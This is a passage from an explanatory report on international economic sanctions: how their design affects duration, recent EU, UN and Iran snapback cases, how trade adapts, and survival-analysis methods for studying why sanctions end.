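Datasets built from news reports contain little about rules like these, so Hana Attia and Julia Grauvogel used the official documents that impose, extend, change and remove sanctions. Their International Sanctions Termination dataset covers every sanction by the EU, the UN, the United States and regional organizations from 1990 to 2018, including those already in force at the start or still in force at the end. For each sanction, it records any expiry date, any provision for review and any requirements the target must meet before the sanction ends.

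The *International Sanctions Termination Dataset* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2021) contains 399 cases, with a separate case for each sender. If the EU and the United States both sanction Zimbabwe, that counts as two cases, so researchers can see when one sender leaves and the other stays. This fills part of the gap in the older datasets, although the EU still counts as a single sender.

Attia and Grauvogel found that sanctions lasted significantly longer if the sender had invested in monitoring them or had changed its goals along the way. They ended sooner if the sender had clearly stated what the target must do.

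There are good reasons to think design has these effects. A target that knows the terms can decide to meet them, and public terms make it harder for a sender to demand more later. They also give coalition members an agreed point at which to stop. A sender that changes its goals makes compliance less likely, because a target that expects a second demand after the first has less reason to meet either. Monitoring bodies keep finding violations, which gives governments reasons to continue. *How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia 2020) also cites an argument that governments keep sanctions in which they have invested heavily because ending them would waste the investment.

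But the design of sanctions and their duration both reflect how determined the sender is or how difficult the dispute is. Governments set up monitoring bodies for disputes that they take seriously and expect to last, such as those over the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programs. They find it easier to write clear terms for a modest demand, like the surrender of two suspects, than for a large one, like the reform of a country's army and police. A government that already wants a way out may deliberately set conditions that the target can meet.

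Senders also have more time to change their goals during a long sanction than a short one, so changed goals will go together with long sanctions even if the change has no effect on duration. Suppose senders have a 10% chance of changing their goals in any given year. The chance that they have done so by the end is 19% for a sanction that lasts two years and 79% for one that lasts 15. The same problem arises with monitoring bodies that senders add later. A duration model can avoid this error by counting each change only from the date it happened.

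Stronger evidence would come from governments changing a rule while their aims stayed the same, or from the same opponent testing two rules at the same time. Recent disputes over Russia and North Korea come close to being an example of each.

### Russia: fewer deadlines and fewer vetoes

The EU imposed economic sanctions on Russia in 2014 and greatly expanded them after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its members have met every renewal deadline, but because renewal requires unanimity, each member could use its veto to bargain. Tageblatt's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026), a German news report, calls this potential for blackmail. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, used this leverage most persistently.

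The largest sum at risk was about €210 billion in Russian central bank assets, which the EU had frozen in 2022. Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository, held €185 billion of it. If one government had refused to renew the freeze, Russia could have claimed the money back. The danger grew in November 2025, when the press reported on a peace plan that American and Russian officials had drafted. The plan would have used the assets for the commercial benefit of both countries (Liboreiro, 2025, *EU triggers emergency clause to indefinitely immobilise Russian assets*).

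On 12 December 2025, the EU's member governments changed the legal basis of the freeze to Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is meant for economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 members, with 65% of the population). Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, sets out how the assets can now be released. Russia must end its war, pay reparations to Ukraine and no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy. The European Commission must then propose ending the freeze, and a qualified majority must agree. The Commission must also review the measure every year, with the first review due by 31 December 2026.

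After this change, the freeze continues by default. Any one member could previously have ended it by refusing to renew it, but now four members with more than 35% of the EU's population can keep it in place against the wishes of the other 23. Germany, France, Poland and any fourth country would be enough.

The rule changed because most governments already wanted to keep the money frozen. But the new rule protected the freeze from a single veto, which their resolve alone had not done. In this case, the design of the rule reflected the senders' determination and also had its own effect.

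Adopting the freeze by majority vote also created a legal risk. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is a foreign policy measure and that adopting it this way violates the EU treaties. A court that agreed could undo the freeze, even though no single government can now block it. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity, and Orbán called it unlawful. Kreilinger adds that governments that opposed the move may retaliate by vetoing other decisions that still need unanimity.

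The rest of the sanctions still depend on unanimity, but members now have to renew them less often. After a change of government in Hungary, EU leaders agreed in June 2026 to extend the economic sanctions for a year instead of the usual six months. Xinhua's *EU leaders agree to extend sanctions on Russia for one year* (2026) reports that this was the first one-year extension.

A separate set of EU asset freezes and travel bans on nearly 3,000 people and companies was due to expire on 15 September. The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026) reports that France joined Slovakia in asking to remove Alisher Usmanov, a Russian-Uzbek billionaire, from the list. A French diplomatic source cited a national security issue and requests from international partners. Latvia strongly objected, and ambassadors extended the sanctions by a week to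 continue the debate. According to Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026), his removal was part of a prisoner release with Azerbaijan.

On 22 September, EU members removed Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, a Russian businessman, from the sanctions list. In return, the remaining listings were extended for 36 months, as The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) reports. Belgium abstained. The listings now expire on 22 September 2029, according to The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026).

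France is one of Ukraine's main supporters and did not want to end the sanctions, but it used the deadline much as Hungary had. The unanimity rule gives supporters and opponents of a policy the same leverage. The other members agreed to remove two names from the list and avoided five further renewals. Members may also have learned that a well-timed objection gets results, though these listings don't come up for renewal again for three years.

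### North Korea: sanctions without a UN monitor

The Security Council imposed its sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, with Russian and Chinese votes, and gave them no end date. In 2009 it added a Panel of Experts to investigate and report on violations. The panel's mandate had an end date, and the Council renewed it every year until 2024.

On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted to renew the panel again, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. The panel shut down at the end of April. It had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Russia said that the sanctions no longer reflected reality. It had asked the Council to make the sanctions themselves subject to annual renewal, which would have let Russia end them a year later,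 but the United States and its allies refused.

Russia wanted to end the panel and to gain the power to end the sanctions. On both issues, it faced the same 14 governments over the same target in the same month. The panel ended and the sanctions survived because only the panel had an expiry date. The senders' resolve can't easily explain the difference, since 13 of the 15 members wanted to keep both. The case also shows that these sanctions did not need a monitoring body to stay in force.

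The sanctions remained legally in force, but Russia was already breaking them. In October 2024, eleven countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The team's first report, in May 2025, found that Russia had supplied North Korea with more than a million barrels of refined oil in 2024, at least twice the UN's annual limit. Its second report, in October 2025, covered North Korean cybercrime and IT workers abroad.

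The new team can be franker than the UN panel, which included Russian and Chinese experts and had to agree on its reports. But the team is an ad hoc coalition of eleven governments, and no other government has to answer its questions, whereas Council resolutions urged every UN member to cooperate with the panel. Governments that distrust the United States can also dismiss the team's findings more easily. Countries that already want to enforce the sanctions have lost little information, but the team is less able to embarrass those that don't.

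### Iran: sanctions that returned by default

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, including the end of six Security Council resolutions passed between 2006 and 2010. The other parties were the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the EU. Western negotiators feared that if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the UN sanctions.

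They avoided the problem by making the relief reversible. Under resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the UN, the procedure works as follows:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council that it believes another party has significantly failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that continues the relief.
3. If it does not, the old sanctions apply again.

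Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this "snapback", because the sanctions returned unless the Council acted. A permanent member that wanted them back could veto the resolution continuing the relief. Galbraith describes such clauses as having three parts: who can trigger them, what standard that party must apply and how long the effect takes. Any single participant could trigger the snapback, acting on its own belief, which was a very low bar. Galbraith thought this was worth accepting to get the Iran deal but advised the Council to set higher bars in most other cases. The mechanism itself was due to expire on 18 October 2025, after which the old sanctions would have ended permanently.

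The first attempt to use the snapback failed. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, arguing that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, and the Council took no action. In September the United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but other governments did not treat them as restored. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

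Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025. They cited Iran's large stock of highly enriched uranium and its restrictions on inspectors. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the return of sanctions by six months failed by the same margin a week later. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27–28 September, three weeks before the option to restore them was due to expire.

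The restored resolutions ban most arms transfers to Iran, restrict its nuclear and missile trade, and freeze the assets of listed people and organizations. They have no end date, so lifting the sanctions again would take a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. Russia and China had spent years resisting this outcome, and they now faced the same reverse veto that had kept sanctions on Iraq in force.

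Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and had not completed the deal's dispute procedure. On 18 October, Iran, China and Russia jointly told the UN that resolution 2231 and all its provisions had expired. Russia and China also opposed reviving the committee and expert panel that had overseen the earlier sanctions. Sanctions committees work by consensus, so even if the Council reestablished this one, either country could block its decisions.

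The legal change still affected governments that accept the Council's authority. The EU restored its own related sanctions on 29 September. Turkey, which borders Iran and had little enthusiasm for sanctioning it, froze the assets of listed Iranian organizations within days. Without a UN obligation, it probably would not have done so at the request of three European governments.

Sanctions can also lose their practical force without being formally lifted. Grauvogel and Attia mention sanctions on China that the senders stopped applying but never lifted. Russia and China openly rejected the Iran sanctions, which makes it easier for other governments and companies to ignore them. The arms embargo also depends heavily on these two governments, which deny it exists, because they are among Iran's most likely suppliers of advanced weapons.

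## How fast the economic effect of sanctions fades

Sanctions hurt a target less as it finds new suppliers and customers. But it also has to do without some machines, parts and technology, and those shortages accumulate.

### Adaptation and wear

A target can start adapting before the sanctions begin. During 2021 Russia imported about $20 million a month of the most sensitive electronics from the Netherlands. That December, two months before it invaded Ukraine, it imported $63 million. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) interpret the jump as an attempt to stockpile in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a series from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE).

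A sanctioned country's quickest response is usually to trade with someone else. China and India bought 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75% in early 2023. Felbermayr and colleagues point out that outsiders can profit from such deals by buying at a discount, and that many small diversions can add up to a lot of relief for the target. Making substitutes at home takes longer and suits some industries better than others. In Iran, trade sanctions raised output in some branches of farming by up to 30%.

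Senders adapt too. The EU banned imports of Russian crude but at first allowed fuel that other countries had refined from it. KSE Institute (2026) notes that an EU ban on such fuel took effect in January 2026.

Shortages of capital goods take longer to do their damage. Suppose a country uses 100 imported machines, and 10 wear out and are replaced each year. Sanctions cut its imports to four machines in the first year, after which it finds enough new suppliers to import one more each year:

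| Year | Machines imported | Machines in use at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| Before sanctions | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 94 |
| 2 | 5 | 89 |
| 3 | 6 | 85 |
| 4 | 7 | 82 |
| 5 | 8 | 80 |
| 6 | 9 | 79 |
| 7 | 10 | 79 |

Imports start to recover in the second year, but the number of working machines keeps falling until the sixth. Anyone looking only at trade statistics would think the sanctions were wearing off while the country's factories were still losing capacity. A stockpile of 11 spare machines would cover the whole shortfall for the first two years.

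### What a gravity model measures

Economists usually estimate the effect of sanctions on trade with a gravity model. The name comes from an analogy with physics, because trade between two countries tends to rise with the size of their economies and fall with the distance between them. In its modern form, the model explains the logarithm of one country's exports to another in a given year:

ln(exports) = exporter effect + importer effect + pair effect + sanction effect

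The exporter effect captures anything that changes all of the seller's exports that year, such as a port strike. The importer effect captures anything that changes all of the buyer's imports that year, such as a recession. The pair effect captures lasting features of the relationship, such as distance or a shared language. The sanction effect is the remaining change in trade between sender and target.

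Researchers track the effect over time by estimating it separately for each year before, during and after the sanctions. An effect before the sanctions began would suggest that firms expected them or that relations were already deteriorating.

The model measures trade between sender and target, which is not the same as the target's total loss. Suppose a sender and an outsider each sell the target $100 million of goods a year, and their sales elsewhere never change. After sanctions, the sender's sales to the target fall to $40 million. What the model concludes depends on what happens to the outsider's sales:

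| | Sender's sales to target | Outsider's sales to target | Target's total imports | Estimated sanction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sanctions | 100 | 100 | 200 | |
| Target has a recession | 40 | 80 | 120 | −50% |
| Outsider takes over business | 40 | 120 | 160 | −67% |

In the recession, the outsider's sales fall by a fifth, so the model's estimate of what the sender would have sold without sanctions is $80 million. If the outsider takes over some of the sender's business, that estimate is $120 million, and the estimated effect of the sanctions is larger even though the target is importing more. A gravity estimate that grows over the years may therefore be a sign that the target is adapting well.

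### Trade before, during and after sanctions

Two studies have used the Global Sanctions Data Base to track trade before, during and after sanctions, and their findings differ on how the effect on trade starts and ends. In *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade*, Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues (2021) found that trade fell before senders imposed sanctions. The effect grew stronger the longer the sanctions lasted, and it took about eight years to disappear after senders lifted them.

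Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, studied complete trade bans that began and ended between 1950 and 2019, covering 795 pairs of countries. The bans reduced trade between sender and target by 58% on average, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 78%. Older methods gave 38% on the same data, or 45% when they took account of the lifting of sanctions. Most of the gap between 38% and 58% arose because the older method gave too much weight to cases with small effects, and the rest because it mixed in years after the sanctions had ended.

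Kwon and colleagues found no significant change in trade before the bans began. If anything, their estimates for those years are slightly above zero, as stockpiling would produce. The bans' effect on trade seemed stronger after five years. On average, trade came close to its old level within about a year of a ban's end, much sooner than Dai and colleagues found.

The average combines very different recoveries from short and long bans. After bans of up to six years, trade rose above its earlier level. After longer bans, there was little sign that it ever returned to that level. The Bundesbank's summary of the study, *How trade sanctions affect bilateral trade while they are in force*, adds that trade recovered faster if both countries belonged to the World Trade Organization. Recovery may be weaker after long bans because firms lose their contacts and habits, but long bans may also follow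 quarrels that would have damaged trade anyway. Excluding pairs of countries that fought each other directly barely changed the estimates, so direct war does not explain the main result.

The finding that bans grow stronger with age is less secure than it looks, because short bans drop out of the data as they end and the estimates for later years therefore describe a different set of disputes. The bans fall into 37 groups by their first and last years, and only four of those groups contain bans that lasted ten years or more. One of those four, with bans that lasted 14 years, supplies 39% of all the observations made while sanctions were in force. The study also leaves out bans that never ended, such as the one on Cuba. The effects of narrower sanctions, which are now far more common, may change differently over time.

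### Russia's imports of controlled goods

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and several partners restricted exports of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. Their Common High Priority list covers 50 types of goods, including integrated circuits, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers mostly estimate its imports by adding up the sales to Russia that other countries report.

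By that measure, imports of these goods fell in early 2022 to well under half their pre-invasion average. Direct sales from Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland almost stopped. By late 2022, imports from China were making up some of the loss. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75% during 2023.

Other routes opened and closed quickly. In 2023 India typically sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of electronics in a group that includes navigation equipment and digital cameras. In July 2024 the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face sanctions for handling such trade. Sales reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Malaysia's sales to Russia of bearings, optical parts and similar goods peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million in most months of 2025.

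In April and July 2026, the KSE researchers concluded from these figures that Russia's total imports of listed goods had been down by more than half for an extended period. In October they added records of individual import transactions, which changed the picture considerably. KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) gives the new estimates:

| | Official statistics | With transaction records |
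|---|---|---|
| Total imports in 2023 | Well below the prewar level | May have matched or exceeded it |
| Imports from Hong Kong since the invasion | More than halved | May have roughly doubled |
| China's share | Over 75% | Roughly 50–70% |

Microelectronics is the only category in which the new estimates are consistently above prewar levels. The sanctioning countries had given these goods the highest priority, because Russia needs them for precision-guided weapons and makes few of its own. Many of the chips that reach Russia through Hong Kong are probably Western products resold by traders there.

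If the new estimates are right, the controls reduced Russia's supply sharply for less than two years. The estimates also show a decline in 2024, but the records available to researchers became less complete after 2023, so missing records may explain some of that decline. KSE measures the gap between the two sets of figures in dollars, so higher prices could account for part of the recovery.

Product-level figures for the end of 2025 and for 2026 are still incomplete, and the broader trade data are mixed. Russia's "parallel imports", branded goods that traders bring in without the manufacturer's permission, fell by nearly half in 2025, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Russia caused some of the disruption itself when President Putin ordered stricter checks on goods coming through Kazakhstan. By November, up to 10% of Russia's imports were stuck at the Kazakh border. China's share of Russia's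 total imports also fell that year, which Gaidar Institute (2026), a Russian research center, attributes to weaker car sales after Russia raised its recycling fees. Trade then recovered, and BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026) reports that Chinese exports to Russia were more than 20% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, though this figure covers all goods.

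Some shortages persist. In January 2026, Russian officials were planning to take electronics off the list of permitted parallel imports, arguing that domestic or "friendly" suppliers could replace them. *Russia considers reinstating parallel imports of Samsung, SK Hynix products* (Chen, 2026) reports that by October, Russia was considering allowing parallel imports of the two South Korean brands again because its data centers were short of memory chips. Memory was scarce worldwide, so the sanctions were only part of the cause.

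### The price of getting around the controls

Even where Russia found replacements, it often had to pay more. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that countries outside the coalition had fully replaced a third of the sanctioned products and two-thirds of those it classes as strategic. But Russia's import prices jumped by 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022, even though it had generally switched to cheaper supplier countries.

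Chinese exporters raised their prices most on goods that Russia could no longer buy in the West. A Bank of Finland study found that their prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that prices of similar goods sold to other countries rose by only 9%. According to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so the price had roughly doubled. In dollars this looks like a strong recovery, although the volume was still below its pre-war level.

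Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, compared what different buyers paid in the same month. In 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more for listed goods than China's other customers did. But across all suppliers, Russia's premium over the world price was below 50% for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently. Russia paid little or nothing extra for most electronics from outside China, but close to 300% extra for Chinese machine tools, which it has few other ways to get.

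These premiums are rough estimates. Russia already paid China more than other buyers did in 2021, perhaps because it ordered better versions or smaller quantities, and the results depend heavily on how researchers treat extreme values in the data. A premium also constrains a sanctioned country only to the extent that the country is short of money. Machine tools are the only category on the list in which official figures show Russia importing more than before the war, despite the higher price.

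### Do sanctions work early or not at all?

Hufbauer and colleagues have long argued that senders should impose sanctions quickly and at full strength, because time lets the target find new suppliers and allies. In most datasets, long sanctions do succeed less often, but some still work late. Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects after seven years of UN sanctions.

Critics reply that hard cases last longer. Suppose senders impose sanctions in 100 disputes. In 50 easy ones, the target has a 50% chance of giving in each year, and in 50 hard ones it has a 5% chance. These chances never change, so time itself does nothing. Even so, the success rate among the sanctions still in force falls steadily:

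| Year | Easy cases left | Hard cases left | Share that succeed that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 28% |
| 2 | 25 | 47.5 | 21% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 45.1 | 15% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 40.7 | 8% |

By the fifth year, almost all the easy targets have given in and mostly hard cases remain. A researcher who could not tell the two groups apart would conclude that sanctions weaken with age.

The size of the link between duration and success is also uncertain, because journals may prefer striking results. An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if it is about twice as large as its standard error, the usual measure of its imprecision. A precise study with a standard error of 0.1 needs an estimate of about 0.2 to reach significance, while an imprecise study with a standard error of 0.4 needs about 0.8. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the imprecise studies in print will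 report larger effects than the precise ones. Researchers can check for this pattern with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

*Does research on economic sanctions suffer from publication bias?* (Demena, Benalcazar Jativa and colleagues, 2021) examined 36 studies and found large publication bias that had grown over time. After correction for this bias, the duration of sanctions had no significant effect on their success.

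Two of the same researchers later reached a slightly different answer in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk 2025). The paper covered 37 studies, 15 of which had estimates for duration. Those estimates averaged −0.440, meaning longer sanctions were less successful. After correcting for publication bias and differences in method, the researchers got −0.012, which was very small but still statistically significant. If that figure applies to each additional year in a logit model (the most common kind in these studies), ten more years would lower a 34% chance of success to about 31%.

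Demena and van Bergeijk conclude that sanctions should be swift and unexpected, but their estimate only weakly supports that advice. The estimate is very small. If the original studies compared short, easy disputes with long, hard ones, pooling the studies preserves that error, and correcting for publication bias does not remove it. The studies are also far from independent, because 84% of the duration estimates come from versions of the HSE data.

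Under both explanations, sanctions that have produced no result after three years are unlikely to succeed later, but the implications for the next dispute differ. If targets escape by adapting, the sender should impose its strongest measures at once and cut off alternative suppliers before the target can reach them. Russia's rapid return to the chip market supports this approach. If the sanctions lasted because the target was unlikely to yield from the start, acting faster would have hurt it more in the first year without making it much more likely to give in.

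## How long sanctions last and what ends them

Researchers use survival analysis to study how long sanctions stay in force. These methods are best known from medicine, where doctors use them to study how long patients live after a treatment. The methods correct for censoring, which makes simple averages of duration misleading because some sanctions are still in force when the data end.

### Sanctions that are still running

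Suppose a researcher follows five sanctions. Three end, after one, two and three years. The other two are still in force when the study closes, after 10 and 14 years. The three that ended lasted two years on average. Including the other two raises the average to six years, but this is still too low because those two have not ended.

Survival analysis includes the unfinished sanctions, which have lasted 10 and 14 years so far. The five sanctions were in force for a combined 30 years, and three of them ended, a rate of 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1 per year in force. If that rate is constant, the average sanction lasts 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 years, five times the first average.

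The same correction matters for real data. Caetano, Galego and Caleiro (2023), in *On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, studied 539 sanctions from the Global Sanctions Data Base that began between 1994 and 2018. The average length was 4.75 years, and 70% lasted less than six years. But 177 of the sanctions had not ended by 2018. If the average counts their years up to 2018, the 539 sanctions were in force for a total of about 2,560 years and ended at a rate of 0.14 a year. If that rate stayed constant, the average sanction would last about seven years.

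Even this method provides little information about very recent sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues report that 95% of those that began in the 2020s were still in force in 2023.

### Why the hazard falls

The rate in these examples, called the hazard, is the rate at which sanctions still in force end at a given moment. If the hazard is constant at *h* a year, the share of sanctions still in force after *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). With a hazard of 1.0, 37% remain after one year and 5% after three, and the average sanction lasts one year. With a hazard of 0.05, 95% remain after one year and the average sanction lasts 20 years. A hazard can be greater than 1 because it is a rate, not a probability.

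Now suppose that senders impose 100 sanctions, 50 of each kind. The overall hazard is the average for the sanctions that remain:

*h*(*t*) = (1.0 × *e*^(−*t*) + 0.05 × *e*^(−0.05*t*)) / (*e*^(−*t*) + *e*^(−0.05*t*))

| Years since start | Short-lived kind still in force | Long-lived kind still in force | Overall hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 18.4 | 47.6 | 0.315 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 45.2 | 0.174 |
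| 3 | 2.5 | 43.0 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 38.9 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 0.050 |

The overall hazard, meaning the rate at which the remaining sanctions end, falls by four-fifths in three years because the short-lived ones have already ended. No individual sanction has become harder to end over that time. The same sorting of easy and hard cases can make sanctions seem less successful with age.

An individual sanction's chance of ending in the next year could still change as it ages. The chance would fall if the target adapts or if senders don't want to waste what they have already invested. It would rise if senders develop what Elliott and Hufbauer called "sanctions fatigue". As Grauvogel and Attia describe it, the domestic costs of sanctions attract more attention and governments become less willing to give up business for political reasons.

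In Caetano and colleagues' data, the hazard (the chance that a sanction still in force will end) seems to fall with time, though the differences between many of the periods are not statistically significant. Fatigue could still be making individual sanctions more likely to end as they age. The overall hazard could fall anyway, because short-lived sanctions end first and leave the long-lived ones. If the long-lived sanctions in the table became twice as likely to end after three years, the overall hazard would still be far below its starting level.

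Researchers can reduce the effect of sorting by controlling for variables that separate easy cases from hard ones, such as the target's wealth or the size of the demand. They can't eliminate it, because nobody has a good measure of how determined a government is.

### Early explanations for long sanctions

The first studies to focus on duration appeared around 2000. According to Grauvogel and Attia's summary, Sean Bolks and Dina Al-Sowayel found that sanctions last longer against states with centralized political authority because they harm such governments less. A ruler who controls the budget and the police can presumably protect the people he depends on and leave everyone else to bear the losses.

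In Dorussen and Mo's model (*Ending Economic Sanctions*, 2001), governments on both sides tie themselves to domestic groups that care about the dispute. This improves a government's bargaining position but makes the dispute harder to settle.

For example, suppose a target has seized 100 foreign-owned factories. The sender would settle for the return of 40, and the target would return up to 60, so both would accept any number in between. If the sender publicly promises the owners that it will recover at least 55, it can expect a better deal, between 55 and 60. But if the target has also promised its workers that it will return no more than 50, no number is acceptable to both. The sanctions then continue until one government breaks its promise.

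Governments may also find sanctions useful because sanctions create opportunities for side payments, for instance when officials decide which companies get exemptions. A government that gains support this way has less reason to settle.

Dorussen and Mo tested the model on sanctions that began between 1914 and 1990 and found clear evidence that such commitments affect how long sanctions last. Their data end just as the use of sanctions began to grow quickly. Attia and Grauvogel point out that the early duration studies all rely on older datasets and so cannot explain how sanctions end in the 21st century.

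### New leaders and their supporters

A new leader may not feel bound by a predecessor's promises. McGillivray and Stam (2004), in *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, argued that whether one does depends on who keeps leaders in power. An autocrat relies on a small group, such as a few generals or one region's elite, and a successor may rely on a different group that wants something else. A democratic leader needs much broader support, so a successor has to satisfy many of the same people.

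They tested this argument with a hazard model on 47 sanctions. A leader can lose power at any point during a sanction, so they had to divide each one into shorter periods and record what happened in each. This gave them 272 observations, about six per sanction.

A change of leader in a nondemocratic state was strongly related to the end of sanctions, whether that state was the sender or the target. In democracies it made no difference. The Soviet Union's sanctions on Yugoslavia fit this pattern, beginning under Stalin and ending after his death.

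Exceptions among democracies are easy to find. Reagan lifted Carter's grain embargo three months after taking office, and Israel accepted a freeze on new settlements only after its voters had replaced Shamir with Rabin. A few exceptions don't refute a statistical pattern. But although the study detected no effect from new leaders in democracies, 47 sanctions are too few to rule one out.

A new leader may also have the same supporters as the old one, as when a president's chosen successor wins the next election. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) therefore looked at whether the new leader represented different interests in society. They found that leaders who did were more likely to change their countries' policies on sanctions, alliances and votes at the UN General Assembly, but that democracies changed less than other states. They attribute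 this consistency to how democracies choose leaders and make policy. For example, a president who wants to end a sanction may need a vote in Congress.

In trade policy, by contrast, democracies were also more likely to change course when a leader with new supporters took over. This evidence suggests that democracies treat sanctions more like alliances than like tariffs, even though sanctions restrict trade. One reason may be that a tariff clearly helps some industries and hurts others, so it matters more which industries support the government.

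### Bargaining early, domestic politics later

Theories based on leaders and their supporters do not easily explain sanctions that end within weeks, because political coalitions rarely change that fast. Bargaining theories do not easily explain sanctions that last 20 years, because two governments may need some time to find out how determined the other is, but they should not need that long.

Krustev and Morgan (2011) combined the two in *Ending Economic Coercion*. They argued that bargaining matters most at the start of a dispute, and that domestic realignments, or shifts in which groups support the government, gradually become more important. Sanctions can themselves cause these shifts by moving income from some groups to others. Exporters shut out of a market for years may eventually persuade the government to change its policy, or help elect a new government.

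They tested the argument on the TIES data and found support for both parts. A later study by Jeong (2019), *Do sanction types affect the duration of economic sanctions?*, found a similar fading effect for cuts in foreign aid. These cuts made targets give in sooner than other sanctions did, but the advantage shrank with time. Jeong argues that aid cuts hurt elites and the regime's key supporters most at first, before the government adjusts.

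Sorting can make an effect seem to fade even when it is constant. Take the same 100 sanctions as before, and suppose that some factor, such as heavy dependence on the sender's trade, doubles the hazard of every one of them. The hazards become 2.0 and 0.1 instead of 1.0 and 0.05:

| Years since start | Overall hazard without the factor | Overall hazard with the factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.525 | 1.050 | 2.0 |
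| 1 | 0.315 | 0.347 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 0.142 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.100 | 1.7 |

The factor doubles the hazard of each sanction throughout, but it appears to have almost no effect after one year and to prolong sanctions after two. This happens because it ends the short-lived sanctions sooner, so almost all the sanctions still exposed to it are the long-lived kind.

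Sorting could therefore explain some of the decline found by Jeong and by Krustev and Morgan. It is a less convincing explanation for the growing importance of domestic realignments, because sorting makes a constant effect look weaker over time, never stronger.

Later tests by Morgan and Kobayashi cast doubt on the bargaining half of this argument. They found the least support for bargaining after sanctions had begun, which fits the idea that it matters less by then, but they also found little support at the threat stage.

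### Compliance and capitulation as competing risks

A study that treats target compliance and sender capitulation simply as endings can miss important causes. Suppose, for illustration, that political instability makes targets more likely to comply but makes senders less likely to give up, because they expect the government to fall:

| | Hazard of compliance | Hazard of capitulation | Total hazard | Endings by compliance |
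|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable target | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 33% |
| Unstable target | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 67% |

Sanctions last 3.3 years on average with or without instability. But instability doubles the share of targets that comply, an effect that a study of duration alone would miss.

Sanctions can end because the target complies or because the sender capitulates. *The termination of international sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) uses a competing-risks model to estimate the hazard of each ending separately, and finds that the two have different causes. Targets were more likely to comply if they had weak economies and volatile politics. Senders were more likely to capitulate if they were politically aligned with the target or changed leaders.

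A friendly relationship with the target made the sender more likely to give up. This fits poorly with Drezner's claim about allies and better with Morgan and Kobayashi's account, although the allies most willing to concede may have done so before sanctions began.

The result for leaders seems to contradict McGillivray and Stam. Caetano and colleagues note that the 2020 study covers only American and EU sanctions, so the senders were democracies, where McGillivray and Stam expected a change of leader to make no difference. The results may differ partly because they combined capitulation by the sender with compliance by the target. If a new leader in the sending country makes capitulation more likely, and the target therefore becomes less willing to comply, the overall rate at which sanctions end may barely change. McGillivray and Stam also studied older sanctions, and far fewer of them.

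Caetano and colleagues ran a competing-risks model on their 539 sanctions, with a wider range of senders. They divided each sanction into years. At the end of each year it was still in force, had ended by compliance or had ended by capitulation. The model gives each type of ending a score based on the sanction's characteristics and turns the scores into probabilities. If *a* is the score for compliance and *b* the score for capitulation, the chance of compliance in a given year is:

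*e*^*a* / (1 + *e*^*a* + *e*^*b*)

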